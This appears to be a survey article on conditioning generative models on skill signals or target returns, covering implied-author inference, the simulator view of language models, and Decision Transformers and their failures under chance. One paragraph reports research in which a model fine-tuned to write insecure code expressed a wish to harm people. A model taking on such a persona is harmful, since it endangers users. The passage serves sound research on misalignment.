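# Conditioning generative models on author skill or target return: how far it raises or lowers competence

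## What it means to condition a model on skill

A generative model learns statistical patterns in a body of data and produces new data of the same kind, such as text, chess games, or robot actions. The data usually come from people or machines of very unequal ability. For example, a large collection of code includes both professional engineers' work and students' first attempts. Conditioning a model means fixing part of its input so that it predicts what would follow, without changing its weights (the numbers set by training). Conditioning on skill means that the fixed input indicates how good the author is. This input may be a chess rating, a target score, a tag that marks good examples, the name of a well-known programmer, or a page of careful work for the model to continue.

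### Predicting text by many authors

A language model generates text one token at a time, a token being a word or a piece of one. In *Language Models as Agent Models*, Andreas (2022) defines a language model as a conditional distribution, which gives a probability for each possible next token given all the tokens so far. During training, the model receives the opening of a document and assigns these probabilities, and an algorithm then adjusts the model's weights to make the token that actually came next more probable. Training therefore rewards matching the document, including its mistakes, regardless of whether the writing is good or the code is correct.

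Ability nevertheless matters to the prediction, because a document tends to keep the same author from its first line to its last, and a student who has mishandled one loop will probably mishandle another. Xie, Liang and colleagues (2021), in *An Explanation of In-context Learning as Implicit Bayesian Inference*, made coherence of this kind the basis of a theory of in-context learning, which is a model's ability to pick up a task from a few examples in its input. In their theory each training document depends on a hidden "concept" that stays fixed throughout. A model can predict the later sentences well only by working out the concept from the earlier ones, and it applies the same inference to a prompt. If the hidden variable is the author, their equation becomes

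p(next | context) = Σₐ p(a | context) × p(next | a, context)

where *a* ranges over the kinds of author in the data. The factor p(a | context) is the probability that author *a* wrote the context, and p(next | a, context) is the probability that this author would continue it in a given way. *In-context learning and Occam's razor* (2024) has the same sum, with labels that mark the one factor as inferring the hidden variable and the other as conditioning on it. Neither paper is about skill; the hidden variable may be a topic, a style or the parameters of a task. But *a* can stand for a level of ability as well as for anything else, and in that case the implied author, meaning the kind of writer that the context makes likely, comes with a level of ability too.

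Suppose, for example, that experts and novices each wrote half the code in a training set. Experts make an error on 5% of their lines and novices on 40%, and for a given author the errors on different lines are independent. With no context, the expected error rate on the next line is the average of the two rates, or 22.5%. If the context is a single line that contains an error, a novice is eight times as likely as an expert to have written it. The probability that the author is an expert therefore falls from 1/2 to 1/9, and the expected error rate on the next line rises to 1/9 × 5% + 8/9 × 40%, or about 36%. The same calculation gives the other rows below, where the "header" is an opening comment that experts write nine times as often as novices do.

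| Context (invented figures) | Probability of an expert | Expected error rate, next line |
|---|---|---|
| None | 50% | 22.5% |
| One buggy line | 11% | 36% |
| One clean line | 61% | 19% |
| The header | 90% | 8.5% |
| The header, then one buggy line | 53% | 21% |
| Ten clean lines | 99% | 5.3% |

A bug moves the estimate much further than a clean line, because both kinds of programmer write mostly clean lines but only one writes many bad ones. It takes five clean lines to outweigh one bug, and one bug under the header cancels nearly all of the header's effect. Identifying the author also improves prediction. A model that ignored the author and predicted an error with probability 22.5% on every line would have an average log loss, the measure used to train language models, of about 0.77 bits per line. Knowing which kind of programmer wrote the line would reduce that to about 0.63 bits. Training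 pushes the weights towards this lower loss, even though judging programmers is not an explicit goal.

In this simple picture, no signal can take the error rate below 5% or above 40%, because the prediction is a weighted average of the two authors' rates and the signal changes only the weights. The picture rests on strong assumptions: the model fits its training data exactly, which Xie and colleagues also assume, every author keeps to one error rate, and the user samples from the predicted distribution without altering it. Prompts also seldom look like training documents. Xie and colleagues prove that a model can still identify the right concept as examples accumulate, but only where each example carries more information about the concept than the prompt's unusual format takes away.

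Trained networks show some of this behaviour. Andreas built a toy encyclopedia in which a third of the authors believed one set of propositions, a third believed another, and a third believed both sets, even where they contradicted each other. He trained a small recurrent network on 10,000 of its articles, each ten propositions long and with no label identifying its author. A probe (a simple classifier that reads a fact from a model's internal activations) recovered the type of author with 98% accuracy from the network's state at the fifth token. When he set the network's starting state to the average for one of the consistent types, it produced that type's propositions 89% of the time. He also describes a 2017 experiment by Radford and colleagues on 82 million Amazon reviews, in which a single neuron indicated with 92% accuracy whether a reviewer liked the product, and setting that neuron's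 value by hand changed the tone of the generated reviews. These are favourable cases, because the encyclopedia had little in it to infer except the author, and sentiment is much easier to read from a text's wording than skill is. Andreas concedes that larger models infer their authors less cleanly, since they contradict themselves within a single document.

### Simulators, base models and post-training

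A network trained on the Andreas encyclopedia will state a proposition in one article and contradict it in the next, so it makes little sense to ask what the network as a whole believes. The beliefs belong to the authors it imitates. *Simulators*, published under the pseudonym janus (2022), introduced the terms that much of the later discussion uses. It calls the trained network a simulator, and the characters and processes that appear in its output simulacra. It compares the simulator to the laws of physics, which govern every stroke of a student's pen during an exam. If the student fails, nobody concludes that the laws of physics are bad at the subject, and another student under the same laws may pass.

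Janus concludes from this that a model trained for prediction can simulate agents with any goal and any degree of competence, "bounded above but not below by the model's power". Improving the predictor therefore does not by itself make the simulated agents more skilled. For example, a stronger model of a weak chess player imitates the weak play more accurately.

*Conditioning Predictive Models* (Hubinger, Jermyn and colleagues, 2023) argues that a strong predictor has to model more than the author, because what people write depends on their surroundings. It needs some model of the world that produced the text and of the process that collected it, with more detail near the writer and less further away. A faultless page may come from an expert, a novice with a good editor, or a collection filtered for quality, and each implies something different about the next page. The formula still holds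 if *a* ranges over whole situations in which text arises, rather than over people alone.

This applies most directly to base models, which are language models trained only to predict text. The assistants people use have also had post-training, in which developers adjust the weights further so that the model follows instructions, answers helpfully or reasons at length. Marks, Lindsey and Olah (2026) argue in *The Persona Selection Model* that the simulator picture still largely applies to these assistants. A base model can already serve as a crude assistant if its input includes a few sample conversations with a helpful one. In their view, post-training refines that character, "the Assistant", without replacing the machinery that simulates characters. Anthropic's *persona selection model*, a short account for general readers, describes the stage before post-training as "pure roleplay".

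Marks and colleagues are unsure how complete this account is. The views they consider range from the model having no goals of its own, so that every goal belongs to some character, to the model having its own aims and only playing the part of the Assistant. They also expect that much heavier post-training could make the account less accurate. Hubinger and colleagues use "conditioning" broadly enough to include fine-tuning (further training on a narrower set of examples), since it can also shift a model towards one kind of continuation. But fine-tuning changes the weights, and it can in principle add abilities that no input would have drawn out before. In the narrower sense, conditioning leaves the weights fixed and changes only which of the model's existing abilities appear.

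### Effective competence and capability

A model's effective competence is how well it performs a task under a given input. Its capability is the best performance that any input could get from the same weights. In the invented example, the model's error rate is 22.5% with an empty context and close to 5% with the best possible input, so its effective competence with an empty context is well below its capability.

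Marks and colleagues give the realistic example of base models trained on large amounts of good and bad code. Many developers think these models can write high-quality code but often do not, because it is not always the most probable continuation. On this view, post-training mainly draws out an existing ability. Marks and colleagues cite some support for this from Guo and colleagues (2025), who found that models struggle to learn encryption schemes that are rare in their original training text. But they also cite contrary evidence from Donoway and colleagues (2025), whose small models seem to have learned to solve hard chess puzzles from scratch during fine-tuning. So when an ability appears only after further training, one cannot assume that a clever enough prompt would have produced it.

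A single test score is hard to interpret because it records a model's effective competence under only one prompt. In *Simulators*, janus argues that no such score can be expected to reach the upper limit of what the model can do, because many other prompts could have set the same task. Failures are also ambiguous. Marks and colleagues imagine a character in a story who says that water boils at 50°C. The author may have wanted the character to be wrong, or may have believed the figure. When an assistant miscounts the letters in a word, they suspect the model is more like the author who believed the figure, in that it is trying to portray a competent assistant but lacks the ability. The two kinds of error look the same from the outside, but a better signal could remove only the deliberate kind.

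The question matters for AI safety because researchers increasingly attribute a model's bad behaviour to a character it is playing. Betley and colleagues (2025) trained a model to write insecure code in reply to ordinary requests, and found that it also expressed a wish to harm people. Marks and colleagues explain that training made the model more likely to play the sort of person who would write such code unasked. If they are right, the danger depends a good deal on how able that character is. The insecure code is evidence both for a malicious engineer, who may be skilled, and for a poor engineer who leaves vulnerabilities in by accident. Janus's thesis allows the character to be as able as the model, less able, or as able as the prompt makes it, because it sets an upper limit on the character's ability but no lower one.

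### Signals the model interprets and signals it was trained to use

Some signals reach a model only as ordinary text, such as a name, an instruction to answer as an expert, or a polished style. No developer has fixed how these should affect the quality of the output, so their effect depends on the training documents in which similar words appeared. Hubinger and colleagues point out that a user can condition a model only on observations, not directly on facts. For example, a user might want to condition on an article having really appeared on the *New York Times* website, but can only put the newspaper's name in the prompt. Similarly, a user can add the words "by a senior engineer", but can't directly condition the model on a senior engineer having written the text.

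The effect of such words depends on who tends to write them. The header in the invented example worked because experts used it nine times as often as novices. Had both groups used it equally often, the error rate would have stayed at 22.5%, and had novices used it twice as often as experts, the rate would have risen to about 28%. The inference also depends on what else the model has learned. Hubinger and colleagues imagine a model given the statement that Hubinger has left the San Francisco Bay Area. A model that has learned little about him may infer that he went home to his family, but for one that has learned that he grew up in the Bay Area, an earthquake might be the better guess. Likewise, a phrase that suggests expertise could strongly affect one model's output and barely change another's.

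*Conditioning Generative Models for Alignment* gives another reason for modest expectations. It argues that conditioning favors likely outcomes rather than good ones, so a request for a great many paperclips yields somebody buying paperclips in a shop. By the same reasoning, a request for brilliant code yields whatever usually follows such requests. The post also proposes simulating a researcher of superhuman ability, which is a much bolder use of conditioning because the data contain no such author for the model to select.

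Interpreted signals can still have large effects. Andreas describes an experiment by Lin, Hilton and Evans (2022) that tested models of GPT-3's generation on questions whose most common answer on the internet is false. With a standard prompt, the models answered truthfully about 38% of the time. A prompt that attributed the answers to a careful "Professor Smith" raised the figure to 58%, and one filled with conspiracy theories lowered it to under 20%, although neither gave any information about the test questions. The professor prompt also contained truthful sample answers and a statement of his aims, so the experiment did not isolate the effect of his name. It also measured truthfulness, which depends on what an author wants to convey as well as on what the author knows.

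Other signals are part of the training itself. Developers attach a number or tag to each example in a fixed place, such as a player's Elo rating (a measure of playing strength computed from wins and losses) or a label for a document's quality, and the model learns how the continuations vary with it. The user later supplies the value they want. Andreas considers this approach promising because language models trained with the author's identity are easier to control, and suggests that even a small number of annotated documents might help. Such training makes it much clearer what a signal means, but the model still learns only what the signal correlated with in the data, so careless labels will teach it misleading associations. Someone must also have measured quality beforehand, which is difficult for essays but easy in environments that provide a score. This is why some of the clearest cases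 came from reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which agents act to collect rewards. Decision transformers, for example, could use the return itself as the signal, which is the sum of rewards an agent collects in an episode.

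## Decision transformers: asking for a return and getting it

In reinforcement learning, an agent observes the state of its environment, takes an action and receives a reward (a number that can be zero or negative), repeating this until the episode ends. Most methods train the agent to get the largest return, or total reward, it can. Many of them train a value function, which predicts how much reward is still to come from a given state, and favour actions that lead to states with high predictions. In 2019, two groups of researchers instead gave the agent a return as part of its input and trained it to act in whatever way had produced that return in the past.

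### Returns as commands

Schmidhuber (2019), in *Reinforcement Learning Upside Down*, proposed treating rewards as inputs that define the task instead of as quantities to predict. *Training Agents using Upside-Down Reinforcement Learning* (Srivastava, Shyam and colleagues, 2019) describes a working version that he and his colleagues then built. Their agent receives commands such as "collect this much return in this many steps". The training examples come from past behavior. Any recorded behavior collected some return over some number of steps, so it shows how to obey a command for that return in that many steps.

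Their toy example has a starting state with two possible actions. The first gives a reward of 2 but leads to a state where the only move gives a reward of −1, and the second gives a reward of 1 and ends the episode. An agent told to get a return of 1 in one step should therefore take the second action, while an agent told to get 1 in two steps should take the first. When there are few states, one can find the right behaviour by taking the recorded stretches that start in the current state and satisfy the command, and counting what share of them began with each action.

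Suppose, with invented figures, that 100 recorded episodes passed through a certain state. In 80 of them the agent went left, and 8 of those went on to collect a return of 90. In the other 20 it went right, and 12 of those collected 90. An agent that simply copied the data would go right 20% of the time. An agent conditioned on a return of 90 would go right in 12 cases out of 20, or 60% of the time. In symbols,

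p(action | state, return) = p(action | state) × p(return | state, action) / p(return | state)

which here is 0.2 × 0.6 / 0.2 = 0.6. This is the same kind of inference as the one about expert and novice programmers, with the return now serving as the evidence. The factor p(action | state) is what behaviour cloning learns, which means copying the recorded actions with no signal about how good they were. The return changes the prediction only if some actions led to it more often than others did.

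Most environments have too many states for counting to work, so Srivastava and colleagues trained a neural network to approximate the result. They found that a plain network can learn to ignore the command, because the state alone often predicts the action fairly well, especially early in training when the agent's experience is still uniform. They got more reliable results from networks in which the command multiplies the signals from the state. The agent also gathered new data as it learned, using commands set a little above the average of its best recent episodes.

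After training on LunarLander, a simulated spacecraft landing task, one agent ran 100 episodes for each of a range of commands. The correlation between the desired and obtained returns was about 0.98, even though most of the later training had used episodes with returns close to the maximum. But the result varied between training runs. On a version of the task that gave all its reward at the end, two agents differed only in their random seed, yet one followed its commands closely while the other scored above 200 for most commands and did worse only when the desired return was very low.

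Kumar, Peng and Levine (2019), in *Reward-Conditioned Policies*, independently arrived at much the same method. They reasoned that actions leading to a mediocre return are good training examples for an agent aiming at that return. They tried conditioning on the return and on the advantage, which measures how much better an action turned out than expected from that state. The advantage worked better in their tests. The return version may have suffered from a mismatch that Srivastava and colleagues point out. It was trained on the reward still to come at each step, but in use it kept the same target for the whole episode, so late in an episode it received values that it had seen only near the start in training.

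### The Decision Transformer, step by step

*Decision Transformer* (Chen, Lu and colleagues, 2021) applied the idea with a transformer, the kind of network used in GPT language models. The model was trained offline, meaning that it learned from a fixed set of recorded episodes without trying out new actions, much like a language model trained on a collection of documents.

The first step is to label the recordings. For every step *t* of an episode of length *T*, one adds up the rewards from that step to the end:

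R̂ₜ = rₜ + rₜ₊₁ + … + r_T

This is the return-to-go, and it's easy to compute once the episode is over. Each episode then becomes a sequence of returns-to-go, states and actions:

R̂₁, s₁, a₁, R̂₂, s₂, a₂, …, R̂_T, s_T, a_T

The return-to-go comes before the action, so the model can use it to predict the action. During training, the model receives a stretch of up to *K* steps (20 for most of the simulated robots and 30 or 50 for the Atari games) and predicts the action taken at each one. The training loss measures only how far these predictions are from the recorded actions, so it doesn't reward high returns. If a clumsy move followed a low return-to-go in the data, the model is trained to predict that move.

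To use the trained model, someone chooses a target return and supplies it as the first return-to-go, together with the starting state. The model produces an action, the environment responds with a reward and a new state, and the program subtracts the reward from the target before asking for the next action. Suppose the target is 90 and the first action earns a reward of 3. The new target is 87. With invented rewards, the first few steps might look like this:

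| Step | Target supplied | Reward received | Target for the next step |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 90 | 3 | 87 |
| 2 | 87 | 0 | 87 |
| 3 | 87 | 5 | 82 |
| 4 | 82 | 1 | 81 |

The subtraction keeps the number's meaning the same as in training, the reward still to come. It also avoids the mismatch in the return-conditioned version of Kumar and colleagues' method.

Chen and colleagues describe the desired return as "acting as a prompt for generation", and they set it differently across tasks. For most of the robots they used an expert's return, but for HalfCheetah, a two-legged running robot, they found that about half the expert's return worked better because the returns in its data were lower. For Breakout and Pong they used roughly the highest return in the data (90 and 20), and for Qbert and Seaquest about five times the highest.

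### How closely the result follows the request

To test whether the model used the target return, Chen and colleagues varied it over a wide range and measured the average return the model obtained. Requested and obtained returns were highly correlated on every task, and they matched almost exactly on Pong, HalfCheetah and Walker (another simulated robot). The same trained model could therefore play Pong badly or well depending on the target, so a low score under a low target is weak evidence about the model's capability. The robot models in this test were trained on another agent's learning history, from its first attempts onwards, so their data included many levels of performance.

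In Seaquest, a submarine game, they report that it can be useful to set the target above the best return in the data, and they take this as a sign that the model can sometimes extrapolate. The published figures make it hard to tell how far it did so. Their target of 1,450 was about five times the dataset's maximum, which puts the maximum near 290. Yet plain behaviour cloning on the same data scored 969 points, and copying average play seems unlikely to triple the best episode's score. The two figures are probably in different units. Lee, Nachum and colleagues (2022), in *Multi-Game Decision Transformers*, used the same collection of recorded games and mention that it stores rewards clipped to between −1 and 1, whereas the game awards many points at a time. The 290 would then be a total of clipped rewards. The Decision Transformer scored 1,129 points, but without the best episode's score in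 points, one can't say whether the model beat it.

The model used other evidence besides the return-to-go. When Chen and colleagues shortened the input to a single step, the Breakout score fell from 267.5 to 73.9 and the Pong score from 106.1 to 2.5. They suggest that earlier steps help the model identify which of the many policies (rules for choosing actions) in the data produced the actions. If so, the model was inferring an implied author from past play while also receiving an explicit signal of quality. They did not test this explanation directly, but *Decoupling Return-to-Go for Efficient Decision Transformer*, published in 2026, adds some support. It finds that the model needs only the latest return-to-go, so the benefit of a longer input would have to come from the earlier states and actions.

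### Conditioning against plain imitation

Comparing the Decision Transformer with behaviour cloning shows how much the signal adds. The table includes a third method, discussed below, which clones only the 10% of the data from the episodes with the highest returns. On the Atari games, a score of 0 matches random play and 100 matches a professional gamer. On the robots, 100 matches an expert policy.

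| Task | Cloning all the data | Cloning the top 10% | Decision Transformer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Breakout | 138.9 | 28.5 | 267.5 |
| Pong | 85.2 | 2.5 | 106.1 |
| Qbert | 17.3 | 6.6 | 15.4 |
| Seaquest | 2.1 | 1.1 | 2.5 |
| Hopper, medium-replay | 27.6 | 70.6 | 82.7 |
| Walker, medium-replay | 36.9 | 70.4 | 66.6 |
| HalfCheetah, medium-replay | 4.3 | 40.8 | 36.6 |
| Hopper, medium | 63.9 | 65.9 | 67.6 |
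| Walker, medium | 77.3 | 78.8 | 74.0 |
| HalfCheetah, medium | 43.1 | 42.9 | 42.6 |

Conditioning nearly doubled the score on Breakout and tripled it on the medium-replay data for Hopper, a one-legged robot. The Breakout result is less certain than the Hopper one. Chen and colleagues trained each model three times, and the standard deviation across the Breakout runs was 97.5 for the Decision Transformer and 61.7 for cloning, so the true gap could be much smaller or larger. Conditioning did not improve the score on Qbert, and on HalfCheetah with medium data the score was slightly lower, at 42.6 against 43.1.

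The difference between the two kinds of robot data explains most of this pattern. The medium data come from a single policy that scores about a third as well as an expert, so the episodes are roughly similar in quality. The medium-replay data come from the whole training history of an agent that eventually reached that level, including its early failures. Averaged over the three robots in the table, cloning and the Decision Transformer both score 61.4 on the medium data. On medium-replay, cloning falls to 22.9 while the Decision Transformer scores 62.0. On a third set, medium-expert, which combines equal amounts of medium and expert play, cloning averages 58.7 and the Decision Transformer 100.8.

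When every episode is about equally good, p(return | state, action) in the formula above hardly varies between actions, so conditioning on the return-to-go gives predictions close to those of cloning. Kumar and colleagues saw something similar in 2019, when the return version of their method did about as well as cloning on data from one partly trained agent. With data of mixed quality, conditioning can pick out the better part, whereas cloning reproduces the whole mixture.

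Chen and colleagues compared the Decision Transformer with a model trained to imitate only the 10% of episodes with the highest returns. They used eight robot datasets, six from D4RL, a standard collection of recorded episodes, and two that they generated themselves. They report an average score of 56.7 for imitating the top 10% and 56.1 for the Decision Transformer, though the eight Decision Transformer scores they print average 54.9. So with plenty of data, asking for a high return worked about as well as removing the worse episodes before training. This suggests that most of the gain on these tasks came from selecting which episodes to imitate, rather than from any new skill.

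The Atari results were quite different. Cloning the top 10% scored 28.5 on Breakout, compared with 138.9 for cloning everything, and barely beat random play on Pong. Chen and colleagues had used only 1% of the available recordings, or 500,000 steps per game, so the top tenth contained just 50,000 steps. Mediocre games still show much of what a good player needs to know, such as how the ball moves and what the controls do. A conditioned model can learn this from weak players without copying their standard of play, because the return-to-go marks which games were weak.

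One weakness of the robot comparison is that the two methods differed in more than the signal. Chen and colleagues used a simple feed-forward network for cloning because it did better than a transformer. On Atari, they used the same network for both methods. Emmons, Eysenbach and colleagues later helped to separate the effects of the signal and the network in *RvS* (2021), where they found that a two-layer feed-forward network was competitive with transformers if it had a suitable size and received the right information to condition on. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) concludes from these results that the conditioning seems to matter more than the transformer.

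### Near-optimal paths from random walks

Selection can work surprisingly well even when the data contain no skilled agent. Chen and colleagues' first example was a shortest-path problem on a network of 20 points. They trained a model on 1,000 random walks of ten steps each, with a reward of −1 for every step until the walker reached the goal, so the return-to-go was minus the number of steps left.

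A walk that wanders for six steps and then reaches the goal in two more is a poor route, with a return of −8. But two steps from the end, its return-to-go is −2, and if no shorter route exists from there, the last two moves are as good as an expert's. Every walk that reaches the goal has some such ending, and the return-to-go labels show where it begins. Asking the model for the highest plausible return at each point therefore gets it to reproduce good moves that random walkers made by chance.

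The model can also combine parts of different walks. One walk may go from A to B and then stray from the goal, while another reaches B indirectly and then goes straight to the goal. Neither contains the direct route from A through B to the goal, but the model can take the first step from one walk and the rest from the other. Chen and colleagues found that 15.8% of the generated paths were original in this sense, and that path lengths were close to optimal overall. To avoid needing the shortest distance in advance, they had the model predict which returns were possible at each point and then gave extra weight to the high ones.

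The second test, Key-to-Door, puts the agent through three rooms. The first contains a key, the second is empty and the third has a door, where the agent gets a reward only if it picked up the key. Random actions succeed 3.1% of the time. After training on 10,000 random episodes, behaviour cloning succeeded in 1.6% of attempts and the Decision Transformer in 94.6%. Conservative Q-learning (CQL), a leading method based on a value function, succeeded in only 13.3%, because it has to pass information about the reward backwards across many steps. The return-to-go already contains that information, since every step of a successful episode is labelled 1 until the door opens.

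Cloning only the successful episodes worked just as well, at 95.1%. At a 3.1% success rate, that would be about 310 of the 10,000 episodes. With 1,000 random episodes, and so only about 30 successes, cloning succeeded 69.9% of the time and the Decision Transformer 71.8%. Both methods need some successes in the random data to copy. If random actions never opened the door, no episode would carry the label 1, and a model asked for that return would have no example to follow. Emmons and colleagues found that conditioned methods were comparatively weak on random data across a wider set of tasks.

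### Developments since 2021

These results were notable in 2021 partly because such a simple method kept up with much more elaborate ones. The Decision Transformer averaged 74.7 on nine robot datasets, against 63.9 for conservative Q-learning, and was competitive with it on three of the four Atari games. Later work has kept the basic method but changed most of its parts, beginning with the target return.

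Setting a target by hand requires some knowledge of which returns are possible. Lee and colleagues trained one model on recordings of 41 Atari games and had it predict the range of likely returns at each moment. They then sampled a return from this range after shifting the odds strongly towards the high end, giving the highest return on their scale about 22,000 times as much extra weight as the lowest. The model's prediction still ruled out returns that were implausible in the situation. The model reached 126% of human-level performance from data that averaged 101%, although models specialised in single games did better. This comparison with the average does not show whether conditioning can exceed the best of the data. Other researchers have replaced the hand-set number with a learned one. *Adjusting the Output of Decision Transformer with Action Gradient*, from 2025, describes two such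 methods, one of which takes the target from a value function, so the two traditions have partly merged.

The signal can also describe behaviour instead of quality. In *The Quality-Diversity Transformer*, Macé, Pierrot and colleagues (2023) conditioned a model on the behaviour they wanted, such as where a four-legged robot should finish or how long each foot of a running robot should touch the ground. The model produced the requested behaviours accurately, including, to some extent, ones missing from its training data.

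In robotics, developers now often condition on the advantage, the signal that had worked better for Kumar and colleagues. A return covers everything until the end of an episode, so one good action in a failed attempt gets a bad label. An advantage can pick out that action. In *π∗0.6*, Amin, Aniceto and colleagues (2025) describe such a system from the company Physical Intelligence, for robots that fold laundry, assemble boxes and make espresso. They first train a value function to estimate how far the robot is from finishing its task, and use it to mark each recorded action as an improvement or not. They then train the robot's main model on all the actions, good and bad, with this mark as an extra input. When the robot works, the model receives the positive mark. On some of the hardest tasks, the full method more than doubled the number of tasks completed in a given time and roughly halved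 the failure rate. Part of that gain must come from the new practice and human corrections that the robots received between rounds of training, so it does not measure the effect of the mark alone. *ALIGN* (2026) trains a model to predict the mark without first estimating a score and applying a cut-off.

In most of the tasks in the early experiments, returns were unusually informative because they depended mostly on what the agent did and little on chance. *You Can't Count on Luck* (2022) points out that the usual robot simulations are deterministic and the Atari games nearly so.

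## Where asking for a higher return fails

In a deterministic environment, repeating the actions that once earned a high return will earn it again. But if chance plays a part, some high returns in the data came from good decisions and others from good luck, and the return-to-go looks the same in both cases.

### A lucky win looks like a good decision

In effect, a return-conditioned model weights each recorded action by p(R | state, action), the probability that the action leads to the requested return *R*. This weight does not depend on which other returns the action might lead to.

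Suppose action A always returns 1, while action B returns 10 with probability 0.05 and 0 otherwise. Every episode with a return of 10 contains B, so a model asked for 10 always chooses B and averages 0.5. In the data, B returns 0 about 19 times for each time it returns 10, but those episodes are labeled 0 and don't affect what the model does when the target is 10.

| Target (invented gamble) | Action the model chooses | Average return obtained |
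|---|---|---|
| 10 | B | 0.5 |
| 1 | A | 1 |
| 0 | B | 0.5 |

These results don't depend on how often each action appears in the data, as long as every outcome occurs, and more data would not change them. If half the recorded choices were A, plain behaviour cloning would get an average return of 0.75, so asking for a return of 10 does worse than not specifying a return. A value function avoids this mistake because it averages over each action's outcomes, which gives 1 for A and 0.5 for B.

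In this gamble the user can fix the problem by asking for less. Brandfonbrener, Bietti and colleagues (2022), in *When does return-conditioned supervised learning work for offline reinforcement learning?*, describe a choice where no target works. Both actions return either 1 or 0. Suppose the good action returns 1 in 90% of cases but the recorded agent chose it only 10% of the time, while the bad action returns 1 in 10% of cases and the agent chose it 90% of the time. Cases where the good action returned 1 then make up 0.1 × 0.9 = 9% of the data, and cases where the bad action returned 1 make up 0.9 × 0.1 = 9%. A model asked for 1 therefore picks each action half the time and averages 0.5. That beats cloning, which averages 0.18, but a model could learn from the same data to always choose the good action and average 0.9. Asking for 0, the only other target, makes the model choose the bad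 action about 99% of the time.

Yang, Schuurmans and colleagues (2022) ran this experiment in *Dichotomy of Control* with 1,000 recorded choices and several probabilities. Neither return conditioning nor cloning only the winning episodes produced a preference for either action at any of these probabilities.

### When a high target does produce a good policy

Brandfonbrener and colleagues also prove a limit on how far the average return can fall short of the target. They assume unlimited data, a model that fits it exactly, rewards between 0 and 1 at each step, and a target that falls by each reward received, as in the Decision Transformer. Then, averaging over starting states,

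target − average return obtained ≤ ε × (1/α + 2) × H²

*H* is the number of steps in an episode. At every step, the probability that the reward or the next state differs from the action's usual result is at most ε. From every starting state, at least a fraction α of the recorded episodes collected exactly the target return, so α measures how well the data cover that target.

When outcomes involve no randomness, ε is 0 and the model obtains the target return, provided that this return occurs in the data. If someone also knows the best achievable return and sets it as the target, the model acts optimally.

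The bound divides by α, so rare targets are risky. In ten-step episodes with ε at 0.001, about 1% of episodes contain an accident. If a tenth of the recorded episodes reached the target, the shortfall is at most 1.2 out of a possible 10. If only one in a thousand reached it, the bound is about 100 and guarantees nothing, because every success in the data could be due to accidents. This is a worst case, but Brandfonbrener and colleagues give examples that come within a constant factor of it.

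Good returns can be too rare even in a deterministic environment, because the recorded agent may have needed luck in its own choices. In another of their examples, the agent first picks one of two branches. On the better branch, the right action gives a reward of 1 each time, but the recorded agent took it with probability 0.1. On the worse branch, the right action gives 0.5, and the agent took it with probability 0.5. Reaching a total of 3 takes three right actions on the better branch, which has probability 0.1³, or 0.001. It takes six on the worse branch, but that has probability 0.5⁶, or about 0.016. Asking for 3, or any other positive total that both branches can reach, therefore favours the worse branch. Only totals above half the number of steps favour the better branch, because the worse branch can't reach them. In a 20-step episode, at most one recording in ten billion would have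 such a total.

Brandfonbrener and colleagues built a version of this problem for neural networks. A simulated dot moves on a plane and earns 1 per step in a central goal area but loses 1 per step in a ring around it. The data were 100 random walks, which usually spent longer in the ring than in the goal, so almost none had a positive return. Neither of the return-conditioned methods they tested learned to earn a positive return. When they replaced the ring with a reward that rose smoothly towards the goal, both methods did well, though not as well as the better of two methods based on a value function.

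Their results on standard robot data depended on the dataset. Value-based methods did much better than return conditioning at steering a four-legged robot through mazes, where the recorded behaviour was very random. But with just 25 human demonstrations of a robot hand turning a pen, return conditioning did better than a simple value-based method. The demonstrations were skilled but imperfect and covered few of the possible states. On a set of 5,000 expert episodes, the value-based method caught up.

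### Tests in games of chance

*You Can't Count on Luck* introduces three tasks that depend on chance to expose the luck problem. The gambling task has one safe action, which always returns 1, and two gambles. One of the gambles returns 1 half the time and −6 otherwise, for an average of −2.5. The data contain all three actions equally often, so a third of the episodes with a return of 1 came from that gamble. A model that learned these proportions exactly would average −0.17 when asked for a return of 1, even though the safe action guarantees that return.

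The opponent in the Connect Four task is almost perfect but sometimes fails to play in the rightmost column when it should. Half the data came from a near-optimal player and half from a player that only stacked pieces in that column, which wins only if the opponent doesn't block. Both players won some games, each with a return of 1. The third task is a simplified version of the puzzle 2048. New tiles appear at random, and the agent earns 1 for building a 128 tile.

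The table gives each method's average return at its best target, over three training runs. The maximum is 1 on every task. Conservative Q-learning is the value-based method that Chen and colleagues compared with the Decision Transformer. The last column gives results for the remedy that *You Can't Count on Luck* proposes.

| Task | Return conditioning | Conservative Q-learning | Conditioning on average outcomes |
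|---|---|---|---|
| Gambling | −0.02 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Connect Four | 0.80 (but see below) | 0.61 | 0.99 |
| 2048 | 0.57 | 0.70 | 0.81 |

The Connect Four figure for return conditioning is doubtful. The paper reports 0.80 in its main results, but its discussion gives an average return of no more than 0.2, which corresponds to winning about 60% of games. The lower figure seems more likely, because a simpler network scored 0.24 with the same method. If it is right, return conditioning did much worse than Q-learning on this task, rather than better. On 2048, training the return-conditioned model on all 5 million steps instead of 5% of them did not improve it, as one would expect if the error comes from the method rather than a shortage of data.

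Yang and colleagues also varied the amount of chance and the quality of the data separately in FrozenLake, a game in which an agent crosses ice and sometimes slips sideways. They recorded 100 episodes from a trained agent and replaced some of its actions with random ones. With 30% random actions, the Decision Transformer performed about as well as their own method. With 70%, the Decision Transformer had little advantage over cloning, while their method still performed reasonably well. Luck seems to hurt performance most when good play is rare, which fits the role of α in the bound.

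### Conditioning on what the agent controls

*You Can't Count on Luck* proves that a target is reliably achievable only if knowing that an episode reached it gives no information about how the chance events in that episode turned out. A return of 10 in the invented gamble fails this test, because it shows that B paid off.

The proposed remedy, ESPER, replaces each episode's return with the average return of similar behaviour. One network sorts episodes into groups that help to predict the agent's actions, while a training penalty stops the groups from helping to predict the environment's random events. A second network estimates each group's average return, and the model trains on these averages. In the gamble, every episode with B would get the label 0.5, whether it won or lost. Asking for 1, now the highest label, would select A. In a deterministic environment, every episode can form its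 own group and keep its own return, so the method reduces to ordinary return conditioning. Its main weakness is that it needs a fairly accurate model of the environment, without which the grouping may fail.

Yang and colleagues argue that an average return can still merge two very different behaviours that earn the same amount. Their method conditions on a learned code for the episode's future instead of a return. Training removes from the code any information about rewards and next states that can't be predicted from the history and the chosen action. When the model is used, the method samples many codes, estimates the average return for each with a value function, and gives the model the code with the highest estimate. They prove that this estimate equals the return the model obtains on average, if both networks fit perfectly and the data match the environment. In the two-action experiment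 above, their method reached the best possible average at every setting.

### Targets outside the data

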